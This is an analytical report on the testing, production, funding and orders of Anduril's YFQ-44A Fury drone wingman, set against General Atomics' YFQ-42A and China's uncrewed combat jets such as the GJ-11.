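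Building prototypes with production tooling does a good deal to address the risk that the factory can't build the design. It also makes the flight tests more informative, since the prototypes should behave much like aircraft from the Ohio line. It does less to address the risk of concurrency, which is that the design itself may be wrong. Even with excellent tooling, a factory can build the same weak part 50 times, and Anduril may then have to replace some of the tooling along with the part.

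### What Anduril had tested when production began

The table lists the Fury's main publicly reported tests in order. If a test's date isn't public, it uses the date of the announcement or report.

| Date | Event | Days from start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | First flight | 143 before |
| 23 February 2026 | Air Force announces flights with inert weapons | 28 before |
| 24 February | First flight with mission autonomy | 27 before |
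| 5–12 April | Air Force operators run flights at Edwards | 13–20 after |
| 15 July | Air Force announces first missile launch | 114 after |
| 27 July | Air Force announces exercise at Creech | 126 after |
| 16 October | TWZ reports first control from an F-22 cockpit | 207 after |
| 3 December | Air Force confirms departure for Emerald Flag | 255 after |

The Air Force didn't disclose what the aircraft did on its first flight, how long it flew or where it landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril stressed that nobody was flying the jet with a stick and throttle. The flight was good evidence that the airframe, engine and flight software worked together, but not of how the aircraft performs near its limits.

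In February, Anduril began flying the Fury with inert AIM-120s, according to Particle.news' *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances*. The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, is a substantial load for a small jet because it is about 3.7 meters long, more than half the Fury's estimated length. In these captive-carry flights, the missile stays attached to the aircraft, so testers can check how the jet handles the extra weight and drag and whether vibration harms the missile, but not what happens when the missile is released.

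A day after the announcement, the Fury switched between two companies' mission software in flight, the last major test made public before production began. Anduril therefore knew its aircraft could fly, carry a missile and follow commands from mission software.

Anduril had yet to do much of the testing that mattered for combat. Jason Levin, the Anduril engineering executive, had listed the test plans for 2026 in Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*. They included live weapon shots, flights with several Furies, flights beside crewed aircraft and operations away from test sites. Starting production before these tests was a moderate risk, because a missile launch or a hard maneuver could still have shown that part of the structure needed changing.

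### Flights by Air Force operators

The Fury's first exercise with the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit came two weeks after production began. A Fury flew from Anduril's test site in Southern California to Edwards Air Force Base, where the unit flew it daily from a simulated forward base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) described the exercise as a shift toward letting operators experiment earlier.

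Ordinary airmen ran the flights, not engineers or test pilots, which makes the exercise more useful than another company demonstration. An aircraft that only its designers can operate would be of little use at a remote Pacific base. But Anduril's technicians helped with the maintenance, and Edwards is one of the best-equipped test bases in the country, so the exercise didn't show whether a small crew could keep Furies flying with few tools and spare parts.

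### The July missile shot

In mid-July, a Fury became the first aircraft in the CCA program to fire a missile. It launched an inert AIM-120 at what Air Force Materiel Command called a digital target, meaning an aircraft that existed only as data. Defense News described the shot as an end-to-end strike beyond line of sight.

The launch tested whether the missile could leave without striking the aircraft and whether the aircraft could stay under control as its weight suddenly changed, neither of which captive carry could test. It also linked the order to fire, the software and the weapon in a single sequence.

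Firing a missile at a digital target was weak evidence that a Fury can shoot down an enemy. The testers chose where the target appeared, while a real fighter may jam the radar, turn away or hide among other aircraft. The test also couldn't measure the missile's accuracy, because there was nothing to hit. Firing at a target drone that maneuvers and jams would be a much harder test.

General Atomics reached the same point more than four months later. Stassis reported on 1 December that the company's jet had fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The missile came out of an internal bay, which is harder to engineer than the Fury's launch because the doors have to open in flight and the weapon has to drop through disturbed air.

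### Creech and the F-35s

Later in July, the Experimental Operations Unit took a Fury to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days of flights. The exercise was part of the Air Force's effort to operate from many scattered bases, a doctrine it calls Agile Combat Employment. According to TWZ, the aircraft was number 25-1003, which had also fired the missile. Its quick return to flight is an encouraging sign of reliability. But two of the program's main achievements in July came from this one airframe, so they provide little evidence of how much Furies vary.

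AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) quoted the Air Force as saying the Fury flew with crewed aircraft in "a realistic operational environment", but the Air Force didn't identify the fighters. D'Urso placed the flights at Creech in July. Some accounts make it look as though they took place in September because Anduril revealed that month that the fighters included F-35s.

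D'Urso also reported that the F-35 pilots didn't control the drone. Flying in formation is a necessary first step, since pilots have to trust that the uncrewed jet won't drift into theirs, but it isn't the teamwork the Air Force is buying the aircraft for. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, wrote that the company was still working toward a true demonstration of that teamwork.

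The air-to-ground fit checks that Anduril publicized in September were the least demanding of the tests. Its pictures showed the Fury carrying guided bombs and rocket pods on twin racks, and the company called the configurations "notional". The checks mainly show that Anduril wants to sell the Fury for more kinds of missions.

### Control from an F-22

In October the Air Force covered some of what the F-35 flights had not. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reported that an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, had taken tactical control of a Fury. An F-22 pilot had already given commands to a different drone, a General Atomics MQ-20, in February.

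*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit For The First* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22s will be the first crewed aircraft to direct CCAs in service, so the October test was closer to the planned use of the Fury than any earlier flight. However, the test involved only one drone, and a pilot directing several while under attack would have much less attention for each.

### Emerald Flag

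By 3 December, two Furies and two YFQ-42As had flown from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large American exercise for aircraft in the CCA program. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported the departure. No results were public by 5 December.

The journey itself was also a test. Federal rules tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly, so the Air Force would have needed clearances, and Trevithick and Altman were sure that crewed planes went along. The route is about 1,785 miles, and neither type can refuel in flight. If the Furies flew it nonstop, the trip is the best public indication so far of their range.

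If a Fury could fly no farther than 1,785 miles, its combat radius would be less than half that distance, or under about 890 miles. Its external missiles would add drag, and it would need fuel for a fight and a reserve for landing. The aircraft may also have arrived in Florida with plenty of fuel left, so the flight doesn't establish either a minimum or a maximum combat radius.

In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said Emerald Flag would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain. The CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack meant to win control of the air. He expected the CCAs to play a small part. He also wanted to check basics, such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked.

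Those questions are worth asking before an aircraft enters service, and they show how early the program still was. Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command systems. A useful account of the results would include how often the links dropped, how the drones responded and how much work the drones created for the pilots.

### The crash of the YFQ-42A

A General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff near the company's airport in the California desert on 6 April 2026, two weeks after Anduril's production announcement. Nobody was hurt. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a joint review with the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity.

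A flight-control program needs the aircraft's weight and balance to calculate how much to move the control surfaces. If those figures are wrong, it can move the surfaces too much or too little, and at takeoff the aircraft has very little height in which to recover. The same problem can affect any CCA, because carrying and firing missiles changes its weight and balance.

In Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, explained why a drone maker with decades of autopilot experience had made this mistake. He said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on drones that don't maneuver hard, but the YFQ-42A used a new one designed for sharp turns, which had flown only about 43 times.

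The small number of flights is also a reason for caution about the Fury. An aircraft with a terrible crash rate of 7 percent per flight would still get through 40 flights unharmed about one time in 20. A few dozen successful flights are good evidence that an aircraft basically works, but they can't show that it's safe enough to fly close to people.

General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying on 20 May, the day before it announced the return, according to Defense One (2026). Ground testing continued throughout the 44-day pause.

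Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reported that General Atomics had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production. The company was fairly lucky with this concurrency, or overlap of testing and production, because it could correct the fault with new software. If the fault had been in the wing, it would have had to rebuild those aircraft.

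Helfrich said the response to the crash "validates our approach" of taking risks during testing instead of in operations, according to Breaking Defense. He is right that a crash in an empty desert is far better than one beside an F-35. But the crash doesn't show that the approach finds faults early enough, and the faults testers haven't found yet matter most when production overlaps with testing.

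Helfrich also said progress on CCAs "never missed a beat", citing the Fury's April exercise as work that continued during the pause. Having two suppliers clearly helped, but the exercise is weak evidence of six weeks of uninterrupted progress, because it began the day before the crash and ended within a week. Helfrich later told reporters that the crash played no part in the decision to order both aircraft.

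### Anduril's own failures

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Fury's engine had sucked in a nail and been damaged during a ground test that August, before the aircraft's first flight. Anduril said the nail came from a temporary test instrument and had nothing to do with the aircraft's structural design. That is believable, since loose objects can wreck any jet engine.

It is more troubling that Anduril didn't disclose the damage at the time. When reporters asked in September why the Fury hadn't flown, Palmer Luckey pointed out that the Air Force's ground tests were rigorous and that the service had only one Anduril aircraft to test. Both may have contributed to the delay, but he didn't mention the engine. The Fury first flew two months after the YFQ-42A, though before the Air Force's year-end deadline.

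The newspaper also described problems with other Anduril systems, as summarized in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats using the company's Lattice software stopped during a Navy test after failing to follow instructions. Sherwood News reported that the stalled boats were a hazard to other vessels. In August, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

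Reuters reported a day later that Anduril's Altius drones had crashed twice in Air Force tests that month. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Ukrainian troops had also found that the company's Ghost reconnaissance drone performed poorly under Russian jamming.

An updated Ghost was supposed to solve the problems in Ukraine, but DroneXL (2025) described a video of a Ghost spinning out of control and crash-landing near American soldiers in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the fault. An Army major said the updated model still needed better power management in extreme cold.

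Anduril replied, "We do fail… a lot," and argued that it developed weapons by moving fast and failing often. It said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and suggested that competitors were behind the stories. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told Semafor that this was "what happens when you disrupt an industry".

Much of this argument is fair. A company that never crashes a test drone is probably testing too gently, and rivals have a motive to pass on bad news, although that doesn't make the reports false. The argument is weaker for the Ghost in Ukraine, because soldiers were relying on it in a war. It also fits cheap drones better than the Fury. Anduril can lose a dozen small drones while improving a design, but losing a dozen Furies could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

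The company's rocket-motor business shows that its production dates can slip too. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that an explosion had put Anduril's motor test stand out of use. Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer, promised repairs within weeks, but one source expected them to take up to two months. Four people told WIRED that Anduril had planned to start mass-producing motors on 1 July 2025 and still hadn't a year later. Grimm said the plant was on track. The dispute doesn't involve the Fury, but it's a reason not to treat the early start in Ohio as typical of Anduril.

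### Who judges the tests

Most public information about the Fury's flights comes from Anduril or the Air Force, and both have reasons to emphasize success. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, whose operational test center sent observers to Creech, said such exercises could inform decisions about fielding CCAs "well ahead of the normal process". His center is separate from Anduril but is part of the Air Force, which is buying the aircraft.

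The GAO and the Pentagon's operational test office are further removed from the program. An assessment from either would be most useful if it gave the number of flights, the failures per flight hour, the tests left to finish and the number of Furies already built. An outsider could then estimate how many aircraft the next serious fault would affect.

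## Who pays for the factory and how many aircraft are ordered

The Air Force first ordered production Furies on 17 June 2026, 86 days after the Ohio line started running. Until then, the government had agreed to pay Anduril only for development and test aircraft. The company was sizing the factory for orders it didn't have, using its own money and some from the state of Ohio.

### Who carried the risk

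The U.S. Air Force said its 2024 contract for designs and test aircraft left the production order open to other companies. Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the June 2026 contracts were not extensions of the earlier ones, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force asked all five original bidders for new offers. It did not choose Northrop Grumman, which had paid for its own aircraft, according to Novelly.

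Anduril was unlikely to end up without an order. Both Anduril and General Atomics had jets flying and had done two years of government-funded work, and officials had hinted that both designs might go into production. The bigger risk was a late or small order, because a factory designed to build 150 aircraft a year could lose a lot of money building only 20.

Anduril planned to spend about $1 billion on the site. In 2025, the company received a $310 million grant from JobsOhio, according to the Ohio broadcaster WOSU Public Media. JobsOhio gets its money from profits on Ohio's liquor sales, so the grant didn't come from state tax revenue.

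In return for its incentives, Ohio expects about 4,000 jobs at the site by 2035, which works out to $77,500 in grant money per job. By October 2026 Anduril had filled a little over 300 of them, or about 8 percent. The Fury line started with a crew of about 30, and even three full shifts probably wouldn't need thousands of people. Most of the promised jobs therefore depend on orders for the missiles and other products planned for the site.

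Anduril could limit its losses by spending the money in stages, and in January 2026 its investment still depended on winning large production orders. The company says everything on the line is on wheels (*Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*, Manufacturing Business Technology), so it could also have moved the stations and used the space for missiles. The money spent on training and on tooling that fits only the Fury would have been harder to recover.

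General Atomics was more cautious. Defense One (2025) reported that in March 2025 the company had the space to build CCAs but was waiting for more funding before it finished the production lines. It could wait because it already had a 5-million-square-foot facility in California. At its peak in 2019 it built about eight and a half aircraft a month, or roughly 100 a year, and by 2025 it was building three and a half a month. Its best-known aircraft, the Predator and Reaper, are slower and simpler than a combat jet, but the company had shown that it could run an aircraft factory.

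Anduril had never put a large jet into series production, so having a line already open was partly a sales argument. The Air Force was judging the bidders on schedule and cost as well as performance, and a working line was better evidence that Anduril could meet its schedule and control costs than a promise to build one.

### What the Air Force ordered in June

The U.S. Air Force said it awarded the June contracts four months ahead of schedule. This is separate from the three months by which Anduril beat its own production start date, and it's harder to check. The only public deadline for the decision was 30 September 2026, three and a half months after the award. The Air Force either rounded up or counted from an internal date it hadn't published.

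The contracts cover three lots, or batches, and Helfrich said more contracts would follow for Increment 1. He wouldn't say how many aircraft are in each lot or how the two companies will share them. The Air Force has given only a combined figure for both companies of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. This is separate from the capacity of 150 aircraft a year that Anduril advertises.

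The firm part of Anduril's order may cover fewer than three lots. *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's Mark Shushnar as writing that the company would deliver "an initial set" of production aircraft for testing and eventually operational use. He said the contract also creates a structure for buying more lots over the next several years. Such arrangements usually give the customer options it can decline. General Atomics also called its share an "initial order" in *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026).

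Helfrich said the number of aircraft the Air Force orders will depend partly on how well the companies deliver "capability at speed and scale". Anduril's early start may help it most here, because delivering the first lot on time from its Ohio line would let it argue for a larger share of the next one. If production runs into trouble, the Air Force can turn to a second supplier.

Trevithick argues that buying both designs lowers the risk in a program that is still in development, and that two very different aircraft give commanders more options. The April crash supports the argument about risk, since the Fury could keep flying while the YFQ-42A was grounded. But buying both also costs more. The Air Force will need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of maintenance training, and with about 150 aircraft split between them, neither company gets the long production run that makes each aircraft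 cheaper.

### What a Fury costs

The price is classified, but Helfrich said the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of about a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* gives a range of past estimates for the program, from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft. The low end is hard to believe for this aircraft, because at $5 million each, the money requested for 2027 alone would buy about 200, more than the minimum the Air Force plans to have by the end of the decade.

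The comparison with the F-35 probably makes the CCA look a little cheaper than it is. The Air Force buys the mission software separately, so the price of the jet may not include it. DefenseScoop reported that the portable ground-control system is a separate program too. A squadron needs both to use the aircraft.

At the maximum price of $30 million each, 150 aircraft would cost $4.5 billion. If Anduril built half of them, it would take in at most $2.25 billion by the end of the decade. After the Ohio grant, $690 million of the factory's $1 billion cost would remain. If Fury sales alone had to cover that, it would come to $9.2 million per aircraft over 75 aircraft, nearly a third of the maximum price, or about $2.8 million per aircraft over 250. Anduril therefore needs either much larger Fury orders or sales of other weapons to help cover the cost of the site.

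### Whether orders or the factory will limit output

At full capacity, Anduril's line alone could build the whole planned Increment 1 fleet in about a year. The table shows how long the company would need to build half of the aircraft in each of three plans. The half share is an assumption because the actual split is secret.

| Aircraft from both companies | Anduril's half | At 50 a year (one shift) | At 150 a year (three shifts) |
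|---|---|---|---|
| About 40, which the 2027 request might buy | 20 | 5 months | Under 2 months |
| 150, the minimum planned by the end of the decade | 75 | 18 months | 6 months |
| 500, the target for 2032 | 250 | 5 years | 20 months |

These times assume the line is already running at the stated pace. It probably wasn't by early December 2026, so for now the factory is likely the tighter limit.

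Once the line runs smoothly, orders are likely to limit production. Building 75 Furies between mid-2026 and the end of 2029 requires only about 21 a year, less than half of what one shift could build. Anduril would then have little reason to hire a second shift, and equipment advertised as able to produce 150 a year would sit idle most of the time.

Spare capacity has some value to the Air Force, which accepts that it will lose CCAs in a war. A factory that could triple its output would help replace them, but only if parts and trained workers were available at short notice. An engine supplier that has planned for 20 Furies a year can't suddenly deliver 150 engines, and people hired in an emergency would need training. To keep the spare capacity usable, somebody would have to pay for stocks of parts and extra staff in peacetime, and the published terms of the June order don't include such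 a payment.

### The money in the budget

Between fiscal year 2024 and the spring of 2026, the Air Force spent almost $1.91 billion developing CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. That total covers the whole program, including Anduril's competitors. Part of the money for 2026 came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law Congress passed in July 2025, which provided $678 million to speed up the program.

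The 2027 request was the first to include money for buying the aircraft:

| Purpose | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying CCAs | $996.5 million |
| Advance purchases for 2028 | $150 million |
| Research and development | $1.37 billion |

The magazine gives the program's total as $2.37 billion, which leaves out the advance purchases. With them it comes to about $2.52 billion.

The Air Force didn't say how many aircraft it would buy. The $996.5 million would pay for about 40 at $25 million each, or 33 at $30 million each. The number could be lower because the money also has to cover the first spare parts. Forty would be slightly more than the 38 F-35s in the same request. CCAs were the largest addition to the Air Force's aircraft purchases that year, though they made up about 3 percent of the $30.64 billion total.

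The Air Force requested these sums, and Congress can change them. DefenseScoop still described the $996.5 million as a request in mid-September, about two weeks before fiscal 2027 began. When Congress starts a year with a stopgap budget, the Pentagon usually can't begin buying a new type of aircraft until the full budget passes. That delay could leave the Ohio line short of funded orders even if Congress eventually approved the full request.

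The Air Force signed the June contracts before the first year for which it had requested money to buy CCAs. It may therefore pay for the earliest aircraft from the development budget, which would fit Shushnar's remark that the initial set will support more testing.

### From 150 aircraft to 500

The Air Force has raised its target several times. In 2024 it expected to have more than 100 aircraft "on order or delivered" by 2029. By March 2026 it was reconsidering that number, and General Dale White, who oversees the program, said a decision could come as early as the summer. The June contracts raised the target to more than 150. On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) called this a step up from recently stated plans.

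The 2032 goal counts aircraft in service, which have passed inspection and belong to a unit that can use them. That makes it more demanding than a target for the same number of aircraft on order, some of which may not be assembled yet.

If the Air Force has 150 CCAs at the end of 2029, it will need another 350 to reach Meink's target of 500 by 2032. The two companies would have to deliver about 117 aircraft a year if "by 2032" means the end of that year, or 175 if it means the start. Anduril's half would be 58 to 88 a year, which would take more than one shift in Ohio but less than the factory's advertised capacity. Meink's target is therefore the first that would make substantial use of the factory's extra capacity.

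At $25 million to $30 million each, 117 to 175 aircraft a year would cost roughly $2.9 billion to $5.3 billion, three to five times what the Air Force requested for 2027, its first year of buying. Meink stated an intention, which Congress would have to fund in several budgets, some under a different president.

Suppliers have begun preparing anyway. General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help meet "surging" Air Force demand over the next six years (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*). The report came out on 23 October, so the six years end in 2032. The surge is therefore most likely Meink's target rather than an additional order. General Atomics' expansion is still bad news for Anduril, whose main advantage over it was a production line sized for large numbers from the start.

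The Air Force might also fill part of the 500 with other aircraft. DefenseScoop linked the target to the first CCAs, which General Atomics and Anduril are building, but Meink didn't rule out later designs. The Air Force is already planning Increment 2, which it first imagined as a stealthier, more expensive aircraft. It reconsidered after wargames suggested that many cheaper ones would be more useful in the Pacific.

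Nine companies received preliminary contracts for Increment 2 in late 2025. As many as six designs could move ahead, and the current concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). If one of those designs is much cheaper than the Fury, the Air Force may prefer to spend its money on that design.

White had raised a related problem in March. If the companies finish Increment 1 before Increment 2 is ready to build, their production lines will sit idle. He asked whether the Air Force would do better to buy more of the first aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This would keep skilled workers employed and expand the fleet sooner, but more of the fleet would be an older design. The gap is a particular concern for Anduril because faster production means it will finish its existing orders sooner.

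### Other possible buyers

The Marine Corps is the most plausible second American customer. Aviation Week's *Spending Docs Identify Anduril Role In Marine Corps CCA* reports that the service's spending documents show Anduril has a role in developing its own CCA. A development role does not guarantee an order, and Anduril has competitors. General Atomics' *U.S. Marine Corps Selects GA-ASI for MUX TACAIR Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* announces that the Marines picked the company for the same kind of work, and promotes the FQ-42 for the job. The Marines also expect their first Kratos MQ-58 Valkyrie drones in 2029. The Navy's program was at a very early stage in June 2026.

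The Netherlands formalized a partnership with the US Air Force in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs, according to Air Combat Command. The announcement did not specify the type, so the aircraft could be Furies, General Atomics' jets or both. Even if they are Furies, prototypes would add little work for a factory that can build 50 aircraft a year on a single shift.

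## How American and Chinese uncrewed combat aircraft compare

The defense officials cited in The New York Times article judged that China had overtaken the United States in uncrewed weapons. For uncrewed combat jets, which country leads depends on the measure. China has shown more new designs and already has a stealthy combat drone (one shaped to be hard for radar to detect) in service. The United States has published more evidence of jets that can work with crewed fighters. Neither country publishes how many of these aircraft it builds.

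| Measure | United States | China | Who appears ahead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs shown | Fury, YFQ-42A and several company designs | Four new jets in September 2025, and others since | China |
| Aircraft flying | Fury, YFQ-42A and older test drones | GJ-11 and its naval version; little public evidence on the four new jets | United States for wingmen, China for stealthy strike drones |
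| Aircraft in service | No CCAs | GJ-11, in unknown numbers | China |
| Yearly output | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Software | Two companies' programs on one jet, commands from an F-22 | Formation flights, with operators on the ground | United States, on public evidence |
| Supply | Stronger in engines and advanced chips | Stronger in magnets, rare earths and small drone parts | Neither overall |

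The evidence on the two countries' aircraft is very uneven. Budget documents, crash reviews and journalists expose many American failures, while most of what outsiders know about the Chinese aircraft comes from state media and photographs. Chinese state television reported that the GJ-11 hit its target with its first shot, but it might not have reported a miss. Both countries may also have aircraft they haven't shown.

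### The jets in Beijing on 3 September 2025

China's parade marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War included six combat drones carried on trucks, according to The Aviationist's *China’s New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025). Four of them were new. The other two were the GJ-11, which outsiders already knew, and one resembling the Wing Loong, a Chinese surveillance and strike drone.

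China didn't announce names for the four, so analysts made up their own. Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, numbered them CCA 1 to CCA 4:

| Label | Estimated size | Visible features |
|---|---|---|
| CCA 1 | Smaller than CCA 3 and 4 | Swept wings, slanted tail fins, air intake on top |
| CCA 2 | Smaller than CCA 3 and 4 | Diamond-shaped wings, slanted tail fins, air intake on top |
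| CCA 3 | Wingspan of almost 13 m | No tail, wings that seem to fold |
| CCA 4 | About 18 m long, wingspan of 11.7 m | No tail, diamond-shaped wings, targeting sensor under the nose |

Each has one engine and appears to have an internal weapons bay. The folding wings on CCA 3 would save space on a ship, but Kadidal saw neither a tail hook nor the reinforced landing gear that carrier aircraft normally need.

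Chinese announcers called the two tailless jets "unmanned air dominance planes". CCA 4 is about three times as long as the Fury. One observer measured the two jets from satellite images and found them close in size to the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter, according to TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*. TWZ noted that the US Air Force isn't known to be pursuing an uncrewed fighter of this kind.

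China's lead in designs depends partly on which aircraft count as CCAs. In *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*, Chen classified only two of the four new jets as CCAs and the other two as larger combat drones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, the analyst J. Michael Dahm counted five Chinese CCA projects, one of which was not in the parade.

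Dahm described one Chinese design as an apparent clone of the American Kratos XQ-58 drone and another as a clone of the MQ-28, which Boeing developed in Australia. Both originals had flown by 2021. Similar shapes don't show that China copied anything inside the aircraft, and electronics and software are harder to copy than shape. But some of what looked new in Beijing was a type of aircraft the United States and Australia had been testing for years.

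China's large uncrewed fighters are more original. The United States is behind on them only if such aircraft are worth having, and American planners have been leaning toward larger numbers of cheaper jets.

### What a parade can show

Spectators at a parade can see a drone's size and shape, but not whether it has a working engine, a radar or any software. TWZ's *Glimpses Of China’s New Air Combat Drones Emerge*, published before the parade, warned that the drones might be mock-ups and that some of the weapons on show might be "aspirational". Army Recognition's *New collaborative drones emerge as China's tool to strengthen interoperability* described the same uncertainty about which systems were operational, prototypes or mock-ups.

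The drones that came by truck that day may have been able to fly. The GJ-11 also came by truck, though its prototype had first flown in 2013. Nine new types of crewed aircraft did fly over Beijing, but few governments would want to fly uncrewed jets over a crowd that includes their own leaders.

A parade also reveals almost nothing about numbers, since China needed only one or two examples of each design.

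The Chinese government's information office said before the event that all the equipment came from "currently active main battle systems". Researchers at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), part of the defense ministry, gave this statement a lot of weight and thought it highly likely that one new stealth drone was already entering mass production.

Kadidal was more cautious, judging that the two tailless designs were probably prototypes in operational testing. The physical evidence fits that view better. The four jets had serial numbers like those of a drone unit at Hotan, an air base in western China where the military is thought to test new aircraft, although mock-ups could be painted with the same kind of numbers. If Kadidal is right, the two designs were at roughly the stage the Fury had reached by spring 2026.

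Fifteen months after the parade, one of these aircraft was on the ground at Zhuhai, in southern China, for an air show due to open on 7 December 2026. Writing in Chinese state media, Liang (2026) reported in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* that it still had no public designation and could "potentially" serve as a wingman. That tentative wording is odd for an aircraft that has supposedly been in active service since 2025, though officials may simply be keeping its role secret.

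A stealth drone that the public hadn't seen before stood beside it. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, couldn't find a weapons bay in its belly and suggested that it might be a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or even a target for air defense practice. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept* (Fan and Liang, 2026) describes models, displayed at the same site, of a small fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions. Fu knew of no precedent for building both versions of a current fighter on one production line. The idea could save money if it works, but so far China has shown only models.

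### The GJ-11 in service

The GJ-11 is the best evidence that China is ahead. It's a tailless flying wing that carries weapons in an internal bay to attack targets on land and at sea. The Chinese commentator Zhang Xuefeng estimated its takeoff weight at more than 10 tons, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026).

China first displayed the GJ-11 drone at a parade in 2019. In November 2025, the air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, released a film revealing that the GJ-11 had entered service, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). The film showed the drone in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, which jams enemy radar.

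A year later, state television reported the GJ-11's first live-fire strike, which Newdick (2026) covered, along with the footage, in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*. Zhang said that hitting the target meant the GJ-11 had achieved combat capability. A single hit in training is weak evidence for that, and the reports didn't describe the target or its defenses. Still, the GJ-11 hit a physical target, while the Fury's July 2026 missile shot was against a digital one.

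The GJ-11 took six years to go from its first parade to its announced entry into service. If the 2025 designs take as long, they will enter service around 2031. By then, the US Air Force expects to already have more than 150 CCAs. This estimate is rough because it rests on one aircraft, China may be working faster now, and the GJ-11 could have entered service before the announcement. Army Recognition drew a more worrying lesson from the same history, that a design people once considered conceptual became a real weapon.

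China leads in putting these aircraft into service, but not in autonomy. Chinese state television described operators controlling the GJ-11's entire flight, including its tilt, from a ground cabin that a transport plane can carry to the front. In this respect the GJ-11 is closer to the Reaper, which American crews have flown remotely for about two decades, than to the Fury. The GJ-11 may be more autonomous than state television described, but a drone that needs this much remote control is vulnerable to jamming.

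China also has a clear lead at sea. In late October 2026 the GJ-21, the naval version of the GJ-11, took off from the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan* and landed back on it, Global Times reported. The United States gave up a large early lead in this field. The US Navy landed a stealthy test drone, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier in 2013 but never put it into service. In September 2025 the Navy paid Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman for "conceptual designs" of a carrier-based combat drone, according to the Arms Control Association.

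### Who has the better wingman software

FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA's push for collaborative combat aircraft* argued that the many Chinese airframes distract from the real competition, which is in software. Chinese sources are fairly candid about this. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times in November 2026 that crewed aircraft might direct drones to find and attack distant targets. He distinguished this from a true air-combat wingman, which would need highly advanced AI and was "not yet a reality".

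China's state-owned Global Times usually promotes the country's weapons, so an admission like this is more believable than a boast. But the Fury isn't a finished wingman by Song's standard either, because no public demonstration has shown that it can fight beside crewed aircraft in a realistic battle.

The United States has publicly shown more of the steps toward teaming drones with crewed fighters. The Fury has switched between two companies' mission software in flight, and an F-22 has taken tactical control of it. The closest public Chinese equivalents are the GJ-11's flights with fighters. Beijing presents these flights as teamwork, but footage of the formations doesn't show whether the fighter crews gave the drone any orders.

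China may have an advantage in the aircraft that will lead the drones. Its J-20S stealth fighter, which flew over the 2025 parade, has two seats, so a second crew member could manage the drones while the pilot flies. The American F-22 and F-35 have only one seat. The extra person would help most while the drones' software is immature and needs frequent instructions.

### What the Pentagon wrote in its annual report

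The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) came out after the parade but mainly covers 2024. It assesses the AI features that Chinese companies advertised at that year's Zhuhai air show as either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Systems sold as using AI to navigate or coordinate with other drones generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them many other instructions.

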